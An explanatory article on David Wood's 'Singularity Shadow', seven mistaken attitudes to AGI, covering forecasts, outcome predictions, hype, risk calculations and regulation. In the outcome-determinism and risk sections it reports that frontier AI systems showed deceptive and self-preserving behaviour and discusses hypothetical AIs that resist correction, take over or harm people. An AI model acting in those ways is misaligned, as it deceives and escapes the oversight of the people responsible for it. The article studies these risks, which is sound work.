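# David Wood's Singularity Shadow: seven mistaken attitudes to artificial general intelligence

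## What is the Singularity Shadow, and where did the idea come from?

The Singularity Shadow is the British futurist David Wood's name for seven overlapping confusions and kinds of wishful thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. Wood thinks AGI may arrive within decades and that far too few people take the prospect seriously. He argues that this is partly the fault of the people most excited about AGI, who claim more than they know and so give everyone else a reason to stop listening.

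Wood came to the subject from the phone industry. He co-founded the smartphone software company Symbian in 1998, and by 2012 his teams' software ran on 500 million smartphones, according to the notes for *The Singularity Principles*, an episode of the London Futurists podcast, which he co-hosts. He has chaired discussions at London Futurists meetings since March 2008. He has also written or edited a dozen books about the future, including *Vital Foresight* (2021), which introduced the shadow, and *The Singularity Principles* (2022), which has a chapter on it.

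### AGI and the Singularity

Wood explains AGI by contrast with the AI of the time. In *The Singularitarian Stance*, a chapter of the 2022 book on the Transpolitica website, he lists systems that find the quickest route between two points on a map, suggest molecules for new medicines, win games that involve bluffing, or guide callers through a range of options. Each does well until it meets something its training left out, or familiar things in an unusual combination. A person would then fall back on common sense and general knowledge. An AGI would have as much of both as any human, and would cope with surprises at least as well.

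Wood's examples are dated because he wrote them some months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A single general-purpose model now writes software, proves theorems and holds a conversation on almost anything, so "narrow" no longer describes the field. His measure, how well a system handles the unexpected, does not depend on the examples and still makes sense.

For the Singularity he has a short definition and a long one. The short one, in the preface, Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, is the emergence of AGI together with the transformation of human life that comes with it. The long one, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, has four parts, and Wood insists on all of them:

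1. The Singularity is a radical discontinuity, without precedent in human history.
2. Its trigger is the emergence of AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans.
3. Once the change starts it is over quickly, within perhaps a decade at most.
4. Its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee.

Little of this is new, and Wood credits his sources. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge added the idea of unpredictability in 1983, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. None of Wood's four parts requires exponential growth, people merging with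 their machines, or an AI that "wakes up", and he left these out on purpose. He thinks the danger and the promise come from what a system can do, whether or not it feels anything.

The two definitions do not quite match. An AGI in Wood's sense need only equal a person, whereas the four-part definition requires AIs that surpass people across the board, which most writers call superintelligence. Wood connects the two by predicting that superintelligence will probably follow soon after AGI, because more capable machines can help design still more capable ones. If AI instead stayed near the human level for thirty years, there would be AGI, and very likely a transformed economy, but no Singularity under the four-part definition.

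Wood also has to explain why people should hurry to prepare for an outcome nobody can foresee. On Transpolitica, he compares the situation to a terrorist's nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when it will explode, but the result will clearly be devastating. This only partly answers the question, because the analogy deals with uncertain timing and his definition concerns uncertain outcomes. An 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, which Wood also quotes, supports him better. Maxwell wrote about "singular points", such as a watershed where an imperceptible deviation determines which of two valleys a traveller goes down into. The sensitivity that makes prediction fail at such a point also means that a small push, in the right or wrong direction, can matter enormously. Wood concludes that people have to act before the process passes beyond human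 influence, and he expects that it will probably be too late once superintelligent AI exists.

### The stance behind the criticism

Wood ends his chapter on definitions with questions he considers hard. What signs would show that an AI system was about to reach AGI? Could a built-in "prime directive" to treat humans well survive in a system that rewrites its own code? What should the directive contain, given that philosophers, theologians and engineers disagree about what treating humans well means?

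Wood distinguishes three responses to such questions. One is denial, the attempt to show that they are meaningless or unimportant. Another is an over-exuberant conviction that they have fairly straightforward answers, which produces the Singularity Shadow. The third, which he recommends, is a sober appreciation of both the risks and the opportunities. This scheme slightly favors Wood's own view, because it has no obvious place, except among the deniers, for a researcher who has weighed the evidence and concluded that AGI is a century away.

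In a later companion essay to Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, Wood instead sorts reactions to the unpredictability of superintelligence into dismissal, fatalism, optimism and activism, and counts himself among the activists. The newer scheme separates people who are indifferent to the future from people who expect it to go well, and makes clear that a sober response should include action.

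Wood develops that sober response into what he calls the Singularitarian Stance. It consists of six claims: AGI is possible; it could emerge within a few decades; it would fundamentally change human existence; humans would find it very hard to control once it began to emerge; some possible outcomes are deeply harmful to human wellbeing; and others are profoundly good.

Wood argues that artificial general intelligence is possible because the brain obeys the laws of physics, so researchers who learn enough about it can eventually reproduce what it does. He adds that arguments for the uniqueness of the human mind have a bad track record, because people used to say that machines would never show creativity or intuition and now say so much less often.

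Wood relies on the history of aviation to support his timescale. The eminent physicist Lord Kelvin told a newspaper in 1902 that "no aeroplane will ever be practically successful". The Wright brothers flew before large crowds in 1908. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel less than a year later, and within another ten years John Alcock and Arthur Brown had flown nonstop across the Atlantic. This example shows that an eminent expert can be far too pessimistic, but not how often that happens. Fusion power would illustrate the opposite error, and *Vital Foresight* includes the heading "Fusion delays". But Wood claims only that AGI *could* come within decades, and one good example of a sudden breakthrough gives considerable support to such a modest claim.

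Wood's chapter on Transpolitica argues that the first company to build AGI would perhaps become the richest and most powerful on the planet, and that the first military power to exploit it would force the others to surrender. Machines would do nearly all paid work more cheaply and to a higher standard. Much of the hope about AGI comes from the prospect of faster medical progress, with cures for cancer, dementia and possibly ageing.

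On control, Wood cites plastics, the insecticide DDT and social media as technologies whose makers failed to foresee the consequences. More powerful technologies leave more room for misuse and accidents. An AGI could also do harm without malice, just as people building a shopping mall destroy the ant colonies on the site.

Wood ends the chapter with a seven-point recap that differs from the six claims. Four of the points describe how an AGI might fail to serve human interests: it may not care about people, it may depart from its programming, its makers may build something other than what they intended, and it can do damage without malice. Wood also replaces the phrase about "a few decades" with a statement that no date is certain enough to serve as an upper or lower limit. He has the word "singularitarian" on his business card, but his recap reads more like an engineer's list of concerns,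 ending with a large potential benefit, than a statement of faith in a glorious machine future.

### The seven attitudes

So when Wood attacks the shadow he is criticising his own side. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, the 2022 chapter, he divides it into seven overlapping areas:

- Timescale determinism is confident prediction that AGI will arrive by a particular date or within a narrow range of dates.
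- Outcome determinism is certainty that the Singularity must turn out well, or that it must turn out badly.
- Hyping is overselling particular methods, products, companies or people as the way to AGI.
- Risk complacency is playing down dangers that one knows about, in the hope that AGI comes soon.
- Term overloading is using the word "Singularity" for several conflicting ideas.
- Anti-regulation fundamentalism is insisting that governments pass no rules that might slow down advanced AI.
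- Preoccupation is treating nearer problems as hardly worth attention beside the Singularity.

People inside the shadow, whom Wood calls over-enthusiasts, make claims that are too optimistic, too precise or too vague. People outside it, the over-critics, notice these faults and wrongly conclude that the whole subject shares them.

Wood describes the shadow as a set of distortions of the stance's basic ideas, a description that fits some of the seven attitudes much better than others. Timescale determinism distorts one of the six claims by turning "could emerge within decades" into a date. Outcome determinism keeps only the good outcomes or only the bad ones. The risk-complacent know the claims about danger but prefer to change the subject. But the six claims don't cover which technical method will produce AGI or what governments should do, so hyping and anti-regulation fundamentalism don't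 distort any of them. Wood has to object to these two attitudes on other grounds, such as scientific honesty and the history of regulation.

Preoccupation is the oddest item on the list because someone could reach it by accepting all six claims and reasoning that, if the coming change is that large, nothing smaller is worth the effort. Wood has practical reasons for resisting this conclusion, but someone who holds it may agree with him on every fact about AGI. The shadow therefore includes both mistaken beliefs and bad habits among people whose beliefs Wood shares.

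### From *Vital Foresight* to *The Singularity Principles*

Wood began *Vital Foresight* in August 2020 and invited readers to comment on draft chapters the following May, according to *A preview of Vital Foresight* (Wood, 2021). The ebook came out on 23 June 2021 and the paperback on 3 July. The 642-page book is subtitled *The Case for Active Transhumanism*. Transhumanism is the philosophy that people can and should develop to higher levels, physically, mentally and socially, by rational methods. Friends had urged Wood to keep the word off the cover because they thought it was toxic, but he kept it and devoted part of the book to how an idea he valued had acquired such a bad name.

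His answer included a "transhumanist shadow". *Twenty key themes in Vital Foresight* (Wood, 2021) describes this as eight areas of attitude and practice among people associated with the movement that "(rightly) attract criticism". Wood contrasts the shadow with thirteen core values, and lists sixteen further criticisms of transhumanism that he considers unfair or confused. The scheme thus separates the sound version of an idea from the bad behaviour associated with it and from mistaken objections to it.

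The last chapter of Wood's *Vital Foresight* (2021) applies the same scheme to AGI under three consecutive headings, "Why I am a singularitarian", "Singularity shadow" and "Unsound criticisms". The 2022 book expands each heading into a chapter, in the same order: the Singularitarian Stance, the Singularity Shadow, and the denial of the Singularity. Wood uses "denial" to mean a refusal to take AGI seriously, which he attributes in Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* to emotion and ideology as well as bad reasoning.

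The 2021 contents complicate the parallel, because the chapter on criticisms of transhumanism includes "Wishful thinking", the fault Wood finds in enthusiasts for AGI. The chapter has sixteen topics, which matches his count of unfair or confused objections. Presumably he rejects the charge when critics aim it at a whole philosophy but accepts it against some of that philosophy's supporters. The concept of a shadow is meant to draw this distinction, and he makes it explicit in his Mindplex Magazine article, which presents both shadows as deviations from valuable core ideas. He writes there that calling himself a singularitarian does not mean that he is complacent about risk or thinks a good outcome inevitable.

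Wood decided that the practical proposals at the end of *Vital Foresight*, a set of 21 principles for managing powerful technologies, needed a short book of their own. He put a draft of a little over 50,000 words online on 8 June 2022 and planned to publish it in July (Wood, 2022, *Pre-publication review*). The shadow had been one heading in the final chapter of *Vital Foresight*, a very long book, and now had a full chapter near the middle of the new one.

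The June 2022 draft lists the same seven attitudes in the same order as the 2022 chapter. It is unclear whether the list changed before that draft, because the 2021 contents list names the shadow but not its parts. Wood also explained the shadow in a video for the Vital Syllabus, his education project, and he notes under the chapter that some aspects of the description have "evolved" since he recorded it. He does not specify which aspects. The note is weak evidence of any real revision, because he attaches nearly the same sentence to the video that accompanies the chapter on the stance.

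## Which predictions and claims about AGI does Wood call mistaken?

Four of the seven attitudes concern claims about when AGI will arrive, how it will turn out, how to build it, and what the word "Singularity" means. Wood makes much the same complaint about the first three, that people treat as settled something nobody yet knows. His complaint about "Singularity" is that the word has five meanings, so it can mislead people even when nobody is overconfident.

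### Timescale determinism

Wood objects to people who put a high probability on AGI arriving within a narrow range of dates, and he mentions 2043 and 2045 as dates his readers may have heard. He compares such people to the Bible scholars who calculated that the rapture would come in 1843. He does not object to forecasting itself, and in 2022 he estimated on Transpolitica that AGI had about a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and about a 50% chance by 2050.

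Wood gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. Spread evenly, the 40% comes to 2 percentage points a year, or about 10% for any five-year stretch in that period. A forecaster who is 90% sure of 2043 to 2047 gives those five years nine times as much, which leaves only 10% for everything else, including a breakthrough next year, a world war, and AGI never arriving.

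The date 2045 comes from an argument about hardware. The argument estimates the human brain's computing power from its number of neurons, then compares it with the number of transistors in the processor of a $1,000 computer, which has grown roughly exponentially since the 1960s (part of what people call Moore's Law). If that growth continues, such a computer will match all human brains put together by around 2045.

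Wood thinks this argument is useful for getting people's attention but poor for forecasting, and he gives his reasons on Transpolitica. Transistors are still shrinking, but more slowly. A computer with the wrong software won't become intelligent however fast it runs, and software doesn't improve along a smooth curve. Neural networks, for example, were a fringe interest until about 2012 and then took over the field. Progress also needs a stable society, and pandemics, wars, economic collapse or runaway climate change could end that stability. Finally, predicting a fixed date encourages fatalism in people who should be influencing the conditions under which AGI arrives.

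Slower chips and social collapse would delay AGI, while a software breakthrough would bring it forward, so these objections widen the range of plausible dates without moving it much in either direction, which is enough for Wood's argument. The slowdown in transistors is the weakest objection, since a company with enough money can buy more chips. The point about fatalism has no bearing on whether a date is correct. Astronomers predict the dates of eclipses correctly, even though nobody can do anything about eclipses.

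Wood gives a better reason for wide ranges in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*. Suppose everyone agrees on seven human abilities that AI lacks, and a research team sets out to supply one of them. The team may fail because the ability is harder than expected, succeed and leave six to go, or supply several at once because the seven were less separate than they looked. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen, so the number of missing abilities doesn't show how far away AGI is. The same reasoning counts against confident predictions that AGI is far away. Wood disputes a 2021 list by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought AI would probably still struggle with creativity, empathy and dexterity in 2041. Models now prove new theorems, which supports Wood's view, at least on creativity.

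But a narrow forecast is only wrong if the evidence doesn't support it. Wood accepts tight estimates for a drive along familiar roads, or for a skyscraper much like earlier ones, because people understand those tasks. If researchers came to understand the remaining steps to AGI equally well, a five-year window would be reasonable. His rule therefore depends on what researchers know, which has changed since 2022.

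Forecasts have become both earlier and narrower. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. That is about 6 percentage points a year, or roughly 31% for a five-year stretch, which is three times as concentrated as Wood's forecast but a third as concentrated as the determinist's. A guest on the London Futurists podcast gave 50% by 2030 and at least 90% by 2050. This guest and Wood both give about 40 points to the two decades after 2030, but Wood puts 10 points on the years before that and 50 on later dates or never, while the guest does roughly the reverse.

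In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also announced a shorter timeline, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. In July, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, had told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

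These people are not all predicting the same event, and an AI that equals the best expert in every field is well beyond Wood's AGI, which need only equal an ordinary person. Still, they had much the same evidence and their predictions differ by roughly ten years, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is 90% sure of a five-year window. Patel's change of mind isn't timescale determinism, since expecting something by 2030 is different from being nearly certain of it. But it does show that Patel would have been mistaken to be confident of a five-year window at the start of the year.

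Wood is less strict with Vernor Vinge, whom he admires. He calls Vinge's analysis prescient and quotes his 1993 declaration, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". By 2023, nobody had built a superhuman intelligence. The meaning of "technological means" is debatable, but Vinge made an unqualified prediction with a deadline, and Wood should at least have mentioned it among his cautionary examples.

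Wood's more recent figures concern a different question from his 2022 ones. In August 2025, he published a diagram giving about a two-thirds chance that the world pauses its rush towards AGI, and only a 1 in 12 chance that life in 2045 is relatively unchanged. He called 2045 "just a ballpark choice" and said that either a wonderful or a dreadful outcome could come a lot sooner. He remains careful about dates in *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026), where he gives a timetable for anti-ageing treatments but warns that "dates cannot be predicted with any certainty".

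Wood's 1 in 12 leaves 11 chances in 12 of a radically different world by 2045, though in 2022 he gave AGI only even odds by 2050. The two figures are compatible, because Wood thinks AI only modestly better than today's could bring abundance without AGI, and catastrophe doesn't require AGI either. Still, he expects more upheaval, and sooner, than his 2022 percentages alone suggest. In October 2026, in *AGI and Social Coherence*, Wood was promoting a survey on how to make AGI enhance social coherence by 2035, a question that makes sense only if AGI may well exist by then.

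### Outcome determinism

Wood thinks humanity faces two possible futures. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) calls the good one "sustainable superabundance" and the bad one "Catastrophic General Intelligence". He criticises outcome determinists, who think only one future is possible. Most of those he criticises are optimists, and he says some of them are cheerful by policy, noticing every sign of human flourishing and discounting the evidence that angry and hostile people are acquiring more power.

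Others have an argument, which is that a supremely intelligent machine would also be supremely ethical and would therefore look after us. Wood gives four objections on Transpolitica:

1. Intelligent humans are not reliably ethical, as politics, crime, academia and business all show.
2. An AGI might work out an ethics of its own, and conclude that painlessly destroying large numbers of people best serves its purposes.
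3. Even if a perfect AGI would protect people, the one that somebody actually builds may be an "immature superintelligence", highly capable but with faults that appear in situations nobody foresaw.
4. Its makers may have prevented it from acting on its own moral judgement, as a defence against hackers or through a plain design flaw.

The comparison with humans is the weakest objection. Wood cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had recruited so many graduates of top universities that people called it "the religion for the elite". The example shows that clever people are not always kind, but a believer in superethics can reply that all humans fall within a small range of intelligence, and that intelligence makes a mind ethical only far above that range. The third and fourth objections are much harder to answer, because they hold even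 if perfect intelligence does bring perfect ethics. Somebody has to build the machine, and it will be imperfect for some time before it is perfect, if it ever is.

Wood quotes a 2025 report in which a panel of experts told a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly that many frontier AI systems already showed deceptive and self-preserving behaviour. Greater capability has evidently not made good conduct automatic so far, though a far more intelligent system might behave differently.

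Wood has also met forecasters who expect an AGI to learn peace and honesty from great literature. He thinks they can't have read much of it, because writers have argued for centuries about whether war can be just or lying can be right. A country that gives up its nuclear weapons may also invite the attack it hoped to avoid. An AI that had learned all this might decide to strike first because an enemy's AI might otherwise do so.

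Ben Goertzel, who founded and runs the AI project SingularityNET, makes a more appealing case for trust. In February 2023 Wood quoted him as saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time researcher on the dangers of AGI, overlooks "currents of love and wisdom in our world", which people can tap by building compassionate, self-reflective AGIs and doing good works with them. Wood presents the case fairly, adding that humanity has survived serious dangers and that an AI learning from human writing will find plenty of good examples in it. He also adds that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero discovered better ways to play Go without studying human games, so perhaps a later system could discover universal morality in the same way.

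Wood answers that a system that discovered morality would still have to decide to obey it. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero also has a problem. AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing itself millions of times because the rules of Go determine who has won. Nobody has a scoring rule for morality, so it is hard to see what the system would practise. Wood prefers the attitude of Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, who points out that nuclear engineers prevent explosions by asking what would happen if the molten sodium met the water.

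Goertzel is not really an outcome determinist, though, because he talks about "maximizing odds" of a beneficial Singularity, and a determinist would think the outcome was already fixed. In his foreword to a 2025 book on AGI governance by the futurist Jerome Glenn, he calls the risks as significant as the benefits. He and Wood disagree about how dwelling on failure affects people. Goertzel thinks despondency is unproductive, while Wood thinks people can't prevent a failure if they refuse to discuss it.

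Wood is just as critical of fixed pessimism, which he calls unhelpful and dangerous. On Transpolitica he cites the science fiction writer David Brin, who distinguished a "positive singularity" from a "negative singularity" and held that nobody can prove one more likely than the other. Wood doesn't fully agree with Brin, since his own August 2025 diagram shows doom as much more likely if the world rushes towards AGI than if it pauses. So he thinks people can compare the odds, and objects only when they claim certainty.

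The claim Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has exactly the form that Wood objects to. Outcome determinism was always a view about what follows once the machine exists, so their claim fits it even though it is conditional and nobody has to build superintelligence.

It also counts in Yudkowsky and Soares's favour that they qualify their prediction. According to the review in Mindplex, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence *with current techniques* would *almost* certainly lead to extinction, which leaves some room for other techniques and a little for luck. They are not fatalists either. They call for an immediate halt and explain what survival would take, which hardly discourages action. Yudkowsky came much closer to fatalism in April 2022, when he announced a strategy of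 "death with dignity" in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke and wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests. Kraus recalls that post at the start of his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). If Kraus is right that the questions are unsettled, "almost certainly" is too strong, and the book does fall inside Wood's shadow on the odds. The headline of the Mindplex review also falls inside it, because it is too sure that everything will be fine.

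Wood's position is close to theirs on policy but quite different in tone. In November 2025, about seven weeks after the book came out, he criticised people who "cherry pick" faults in the work of Yudkowsky and others to ease their consciences, though he didn't mention the book. In early 2023 he had been deeply sceptical of stopping AI development altogether, but by November 2025 he wanted a global pause on AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. He thinks people who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" will rebel, and he wants every warning to come with a credible promise of safer systems that still deliver cures and clean energy.

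### Hyping

Wood says that some people hype a route to AGI to sell a product or attract investors. He thinks others do it out of insecurity, because they enjoy being superfans of the latest wonderkid or need to believe that things will turn out well in a bleak world. The hype leads investors to waste money that better projects could have used, and observers who notice the unfounded claims become more sceptical about AGI in general. Wood concedes on Transpolitica that AI has plenty of hype, with stage-managed demonstrations, cherry-picked examples, and products that fail when somebody alters a street sign or speaks in a different accent.

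An oversold claim and a bold but correct one can look identical when they are made. Elon Musk told investors in July 2025 that Tesla would probably offer autonomous taxi rides to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators allowed it. At the end of the year, the service operated only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI had set itself the goal of an "automated research intern", and announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had met it. Anyone who believed both promises or dismissed both was wrong about one of them.

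OpenAI did keep one promise, but while "intern" is a fair description of its agents, calling them "researchers" would have been hype. In a follow-up that November, the company estimated that the agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users.

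Confidence in a method is also harder to condemn in hindsight. In 2022 Wood listed fifteen ways in which AI might improve, including quantum computing, brain-like chips, evolutionary algorithms, and systems such as GPT-3 that learn from huge amounts of text, to show that nobody knew which would matter most. Someone who insisted then that text-trained models would matter most would have fitted his description of a hyper rather well. Four years later, the descendants of those models lead the field. That person may have had good evidence or may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from Wood's category without looking at the reasons they gave.

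Wood compares AGI researchers to Christopher Columbus, who told the courts of Europe that Japan lay about 3,700 km west of the Canary Islands when the accepted figure was nearer 20,000. The experts were right, but Columbus got his funding and found a continent that nobody in Europe had expected. He was saved by a landmass he knew nothing about, so his success is a poor reason to fund exaggerated claims. An enthusiast could still argue, though Wood does not, that exaggeration sometimes funds discoveries that accurate pitches would not. Wood adds that the voyage brought epidemics, genocide and slavery, which fell on people who had no say in whether it was funded.

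### Term overloading

Wood distinguishes several meanings of "Singularity" in his 2022 book and again in Wood (2023), an article in the magazine *The Singularity*. Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008, uses the word for the rapid disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography did with film. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses it for a time when accelerating technology transforms all of human life and people are no longer mainly biological. Other writers mean the moment when AIs become more intelligent than humans. Vinge meant an event beyond which nobody can foresee what happens. In popular use, the word often means the day a machine "wakes up".

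Wood keeps only two of the meanings, superintelligence and unpredictability. This is practical because the others are separate claims that need their own evidence. The fate of the film industry shows that digital technology can ruin a business, but it is not evidence about whether superintelligence is possible. Someone can think it absurd that people will merge with machines and still expect machines to overtake people.

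Mathematics supports Wood's point about acceleration. A singularity in mathematics is typically a point where a function stops behaving normally, often by growing without limit. The function 1/(*T* − *t*) does this as the time *t* approaches the date *T*. An exponential curve keeps doubling but is finite at every date, so exponential growth alone gives no particular moment when the old rules fail.

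The history of the idea gives Wood's definition less support. He traces the idea back to John von Neumann, but von Neumann's remark begins with "the accelerating progress of technology", so acceleration was part of it from the start. Vinge's 1993 essay describes four routes to superintelligence, two of which enhance humans, through close links between brains and computers or through biological improvement of the brain. Wood's definition excludes both because it requires AIs as the trigger. That choice is reasonable, since the progress has come from AI, but it narrows Vinge's concept, while Wood presents himself as protecting its core.

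Wood makes a useful distinction between two meanings of "self-aware": an AI may be able to inspect and redesign its own code, or it may have feelings. The first ability could make an AI improve faster than anyone expected. Wood argues that this doesn't require feelings, any more than a cruise missile needs them to hunt somebody down. He was still having this argument in September 2026, with people on social media who insisted that AIs understand nothing. He posted an answer from ChatGPT that he thought "rather good", to the effect that an AI can model the world, predict people and carry out plans without any conscious understanding.

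Wood's own definition doesn't settle what "singularity" means, because he wavers between AGI and superintelligence as the trigger. His later posts add new senses of the word. In November 2025 he wrote of a "climate singularity", a tipping point into chaotic weather. In December he distinguished an "Economic Singularity", when AGI does almost every job better than people and most people lose their economic power, from a "Technological Singularity", when superintelligence takes all the important decisions.

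This is the habit he complains of, except that he adds an adjective each time. The adjectives achieve most of what he wanted from a single strict definition. They also distinguish two events that could be years apart and that his 2022 chapter tended to treat as one. A forecast for "the Singularity" with no adjective could refer to either.

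## Which attitudes to risk, regulation and present problems does Wood reject?

The other three attitudes concern conduct more than prediction. Someone can hold sensible views on when AGI will arrive and how it might turn out, and still refuse to discuss the dangers, oppose any regulation, or lose interest in all other problems.

### Risk complacency

The risk-complacent hope that AGI will cure the diseases of old age in time to save particular people. On Transpolitica, Wood says they offer glib reassurances about dangers they know to be real, and ridicule "doomsday scenarios" so that nobody takes them seriously. They fear that a worried public would lead politicians to introduce rules and monitoring, which would slow research.

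That fear is realistic. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The hope is common too. The futurist Max More, a veteran of the transhumanist movement, spoke in a January 2026 debate about the risk of *not* using AGI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he said that we are all dying and AGI could help.

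Wood grants that politicians often regulate badly, but he thinks this calls for a better public discussion of the dangers, with as many people as possible looking for ways to avoid them. This is a good answer to anyone who keeps quiet about the risks, though it doesn't answer someone who states them openly and still wants to hurry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does exactly that. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it now, with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once,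 therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the same calculation would still accept a risk of up to 33%.

Bostrom isn't risk-complacent, because the danger is central to his argument. But the 97% figure depends heavily on averaging. At a 90% risk the average is 140 years, far more than 40, yet nine times out of ten everybody dies immediately. Many people would refuse that bet, and the world's population could not opt out the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, finds such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculation also covers only people already alive, so it ignores those whom extinction would prevent from being born. Bostrom set this limit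 on purpose, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that an overall verdict would have to include other important factors.

In February 2026, Wood offered a different answer to people who say that AI might kill them but ageing certainly will. He thinks they overlook a third option, which is to defeat ageing with biotechnology and existing AI. He hypothesises that people tolerate more risk from AI because they have given up hope of progress on ageing, and that one striking result could change their minds. He wants to get that result from mice, in an experiment called RMR2 that will combine eight treatments that repair cellular damage. The programme's goal is to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice first treated in middle age. An earlier experiment with four treatments fell short of that goal, although the treatments' effects added up.

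Wood says he is part-time executive director of the foundation that runs these experiments, and his essay asks for donations. He supports the hypothesis with conversations he has had, not with data. Bostrom's formula also suggests that successful experiments would not change some people's minds. If new treatments doubled a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, the acceptable risk in a choice between now and never would fall only from 97% to 94%. The treatments would matter more to someone deciding how long to wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime. They might matter most to the people Wood has in mind, who are desperate.

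### Adding or multiplying the risks

People can also become complacent by calculating that the danger is tiny. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) criticised More's essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* for doing this. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe: the AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (pursue goals of its own), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself, and be deceptive. If all eight must be true, their probabilities multiply to a very small number. Wood replied that AI can cause a catastrophe in many separate ways. Someone may hack it or configure it badly, or it may have design flaws, meet conditions its makers never expected, or interact badly with other AIs. He therefore thinks people should add the probabilities.

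Some invented numbers show how much depends on this choice. If eight independent conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If four independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. (Adding the four chances gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where more than one route leads to disaster.) The second answer is nearly fifty times the first, although none of the inputs looks extreme.

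The right method is to multiply the steps along each route and then combine the routes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here transformative AI arrives (p₁), takes over (p₂), and is either misaligned (p₃) or well aligned but resistant to correction (p₄). If each probability is 50%, again an invented figure, the two routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Adding them gives the exact total because an AI can't be both misaligned and well aligned.

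When the probabilities are multiplied, each must also assume that the earlier conditions are true. A highly intelligent AI, for example, would presumably be better at deceiving people and harder to control. If the first of the eight conditions has a 50% chance, and each later one has an 80% chance given those before it, the product is 10.5% instead of 0.4%. In his essay *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, Krishnan multiplies nine factors (the ninth is fast development) and assumes they are independent. He wasn't very worried about this because he expected people to allow for the connections when they chose their numbers.

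Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives reasons to doubt that they will. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, and they hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. Carlsmith also regards his own multiplied estimates as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. Likewise, a catastrophe might not require every condition on Krishnan's list. He mentions the argument that several AIs might coordinate, in which case a dangerous AI need not be unique, and removing that condition from the eight would double the 0.4%. A terrorist with an obedient AI wouldn't need it to have an alien morality either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly reject a single universal product because different factors matter on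 different routes.

More replied in a comment three days later that he had been uneasy about multiplying. He said that after explaining the method, he had avoided it and presented his own factors as obstacles to disaster. He still thought this approach mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but he agreed that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of risks.

Wood was right about the arithmetic, but he was partly arguing against something More hadn't done. He also has to multiply some probabilities, because he says in the same post that humanity's demise would come from a combination of two or more adverse developments. Because the failures he lists vary in severity, adding up their probabilities gives the chance of *some* catastrophe, which is higher than the chance of extinction.

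### Anti-regulation fundamentalism

Anti-regulation fundamentalists say that rules always lag far behind fast-changing technology and almost always do more harm than good. Wood answers on Transpolitica with historical examples. Regulation made cars safer, took the lead out of petrol and moved industry away from CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and aerosol cans that were damaging the ozone layer. Rules on pasteurising milk reduced often fatal childhood diseases, and banking rules help protect people's savings. Nuclear power is hard to regulate, but nobody concludes that each company should decide for itself whether to finish its safety checks or how to dispose of its waste.

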